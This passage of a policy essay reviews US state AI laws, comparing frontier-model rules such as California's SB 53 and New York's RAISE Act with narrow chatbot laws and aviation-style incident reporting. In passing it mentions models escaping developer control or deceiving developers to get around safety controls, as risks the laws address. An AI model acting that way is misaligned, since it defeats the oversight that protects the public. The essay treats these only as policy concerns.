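The gap in the law may be smaller than it looks. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that the collection covers only documents that deal directly with AI. It leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, although that law applies to employers who discriminate with an algorithm. For the same reason, it would leave out general competition law, one of the main ways of limiting a company's power.

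Counting documents also doesn't measure their effect. State legislatures had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). In a University of Florida analysis of the previous year's bills, described in AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, the largest group, 20 percent, was about governments' own use of AI. Otherwise, states mostly regulated harms that were easy to see. But one law that applies to every leading AI company could matter more than 50 laws about chatbots in state offices.

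### What the frontier laws require

Three states have laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

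These laws deal with several of the risks the experts ranked highest. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The definition would not cover a company's use of AI to gain enormous economic or political power, however much that damaged democracy.

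SB 53 also uses the kind of threshold that Hoffmann criticises. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, and a model that can help design a weapon is likely to be large. But the threshold will work less well as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

### From a visible harm to a narrow rule

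The frontier laws are exceptions, and harms that people can see lead to many more bills. Campaigners who worry about catastrophe could fear the following sequence:

1. A harm becomes widely known, and people connect it with one kind of product.
2. Legislators write a rule for that product, because it is easy to define and hard to oppose.
3. Having passed a law on AI, they feel that they have dealt with the problem.
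4. A bill about graver risks then finds no sponsor or time.

California's SB 243, the companion chatbot law that followed Sewell Setzer's death, fits the first two steps. Setzer's mother campaigned for it, but legislators narrowed it before it passed, removing requirements that companies undergo outside audits and report how often their chatbots brought up suicide unprompted.

The final law still requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Neither measure would help much against other dangers. The reports, for example, go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which has no reason to look for signs of a cyberattack.

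The third and fourth steps didn't happen. California's legislature passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, on frontier AI, in the same month, September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, also on frontier AI, in June 2025, one month after the state's law on companion chatbots. Legislators can therefore pass narrow and broad AI laws at about the same time. A narrow law might still make it harder to start work on a broader one, which these cases can't test because both frontier bills were already under way.

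In 2026, states moved away from laws covering many uses of AI towards narrower bills on chatbots, health systems and pricing, but also scrutinised frontier models more closely, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. Washington passed a law requiring companion chatbots to say that they aren't human, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports. By the end of May, each house of California's legislature had passed another bill on companion chatbots and children's safety, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Legislators evidently stayed interested after the first law, but much of their interest remained in the same product. Whether this crowded out attention to other AI risks is unsettled.

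### From a visible harm to general safeguards

A visible harm could also lead to measures that help against much graver risks. It might show, for example, that officials heard about the harm late or that nobody outside the company had checked the system. Legislators could respond by requiring incident reports and audits for all advanced AI and making companies liable for damage. Officials might then learn of a dangerous fault while its effects were still small.

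Aviation has followed this route. In 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The American government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report near misses in confidence. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting. They credit its success partly to the fact that NASA runs it, since pilots trust NASA more because it doesn't regulate airlines.

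SB 53 contains some of these general safeguards, but it didn't come about by this route. It began with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener about catastrophes that had not happened. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It used examples from other industries, such as tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about smoking. Wiener then added similar requirements to SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

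No AI disaster set this process off. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came too late to inspire any of the three frontier laws. California and New York had passed theirs in 2025, and the Illinois legislature had approved SB 315 before the break-in, though the governor signed it the same month. California's SB 53 is therefore evidence that general safeguards can become law without a visible harm. The closest AI example of a harm leading to such safeguards is Australia's response to the Medicare breach, but that law is still at the planning stage.

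Even a general reporting rule can miss important warnings. Wei and Heim distinguish events that cause harm from near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. California's SB 53, as enacted, mostly requires reports of events that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a much higher risk of catastrophe.

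The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and happened during a test of the agents' hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report it. The Medicare breach injured nobody either. A deadline of 15 days, or even 72 hours, would not have shortened Australia's 83-day wait if the law hadn't counted the breach as an incident. Near misses matter most for the gravest risks, because it could be too late to act by the time the first real case occurs.

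Legislators could require companies to report more, but Wei and Heim note that officials may want reports in order to learn from mistakes or to punish the people responsible, and that these aims often conflict. An engineer who expects a report to lead to a fine may keep quiet about a near miss. Other industries often have a separate system for each purpose. A similar arrangement for AI might require companies to report serious harm to a regulator, while a body with no power to punish anyone collects confidential reports of near misses.

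### Risks without a first event

Some grave risks are unlikely ever to produce a useful focusing event. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, the first such event might leave nobody able to pass a law in response. Aviation, by contrast, became safer because investigators could study each crash before the next one.

Power centralisation is difficult for a different reason. A company could become dominant through hundreds of contracts, acquisitions and new customers, none of them shocking in itself, so journalists could not report its dominance as a single event. Hoffmann makes a similar point about AI's energy use and its effects on education and relationships, which rarely occur as separate incidents.

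Such risks have to reach the political agenda in other ways. Experts can persuade officials directly, as they did in California. This works better when they agree, and Saeri and colleagues' panel disagreed most about the risks that have no precedent. Tests can provide more concrete evidence. If a laboratory finds that a model can help design a weapon, it can show officials the result before anyone has built one. Employees may also know about a danger long before the public does, so SB 53's protection of whistleblowers is important.

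Campaigners can also take a new risk to officials who already handle an older one. Jacobson and colleagues found that policy entrepreneurs do this. For power centralisation, the obvious choice is competition authorities, which can investigate a merger before anyone is harmed. They are less suited to dealing with a government that uses AI to gain too much power.

Regular statistics could draw attention to gradual risks. Unemployment can rise slowly for a year, but it makes the news each month because governments publish a figure. Officials could also regularly publish the share of the world's AI computing power that the largest companies control, and decide in advance what level would start an inquiry.
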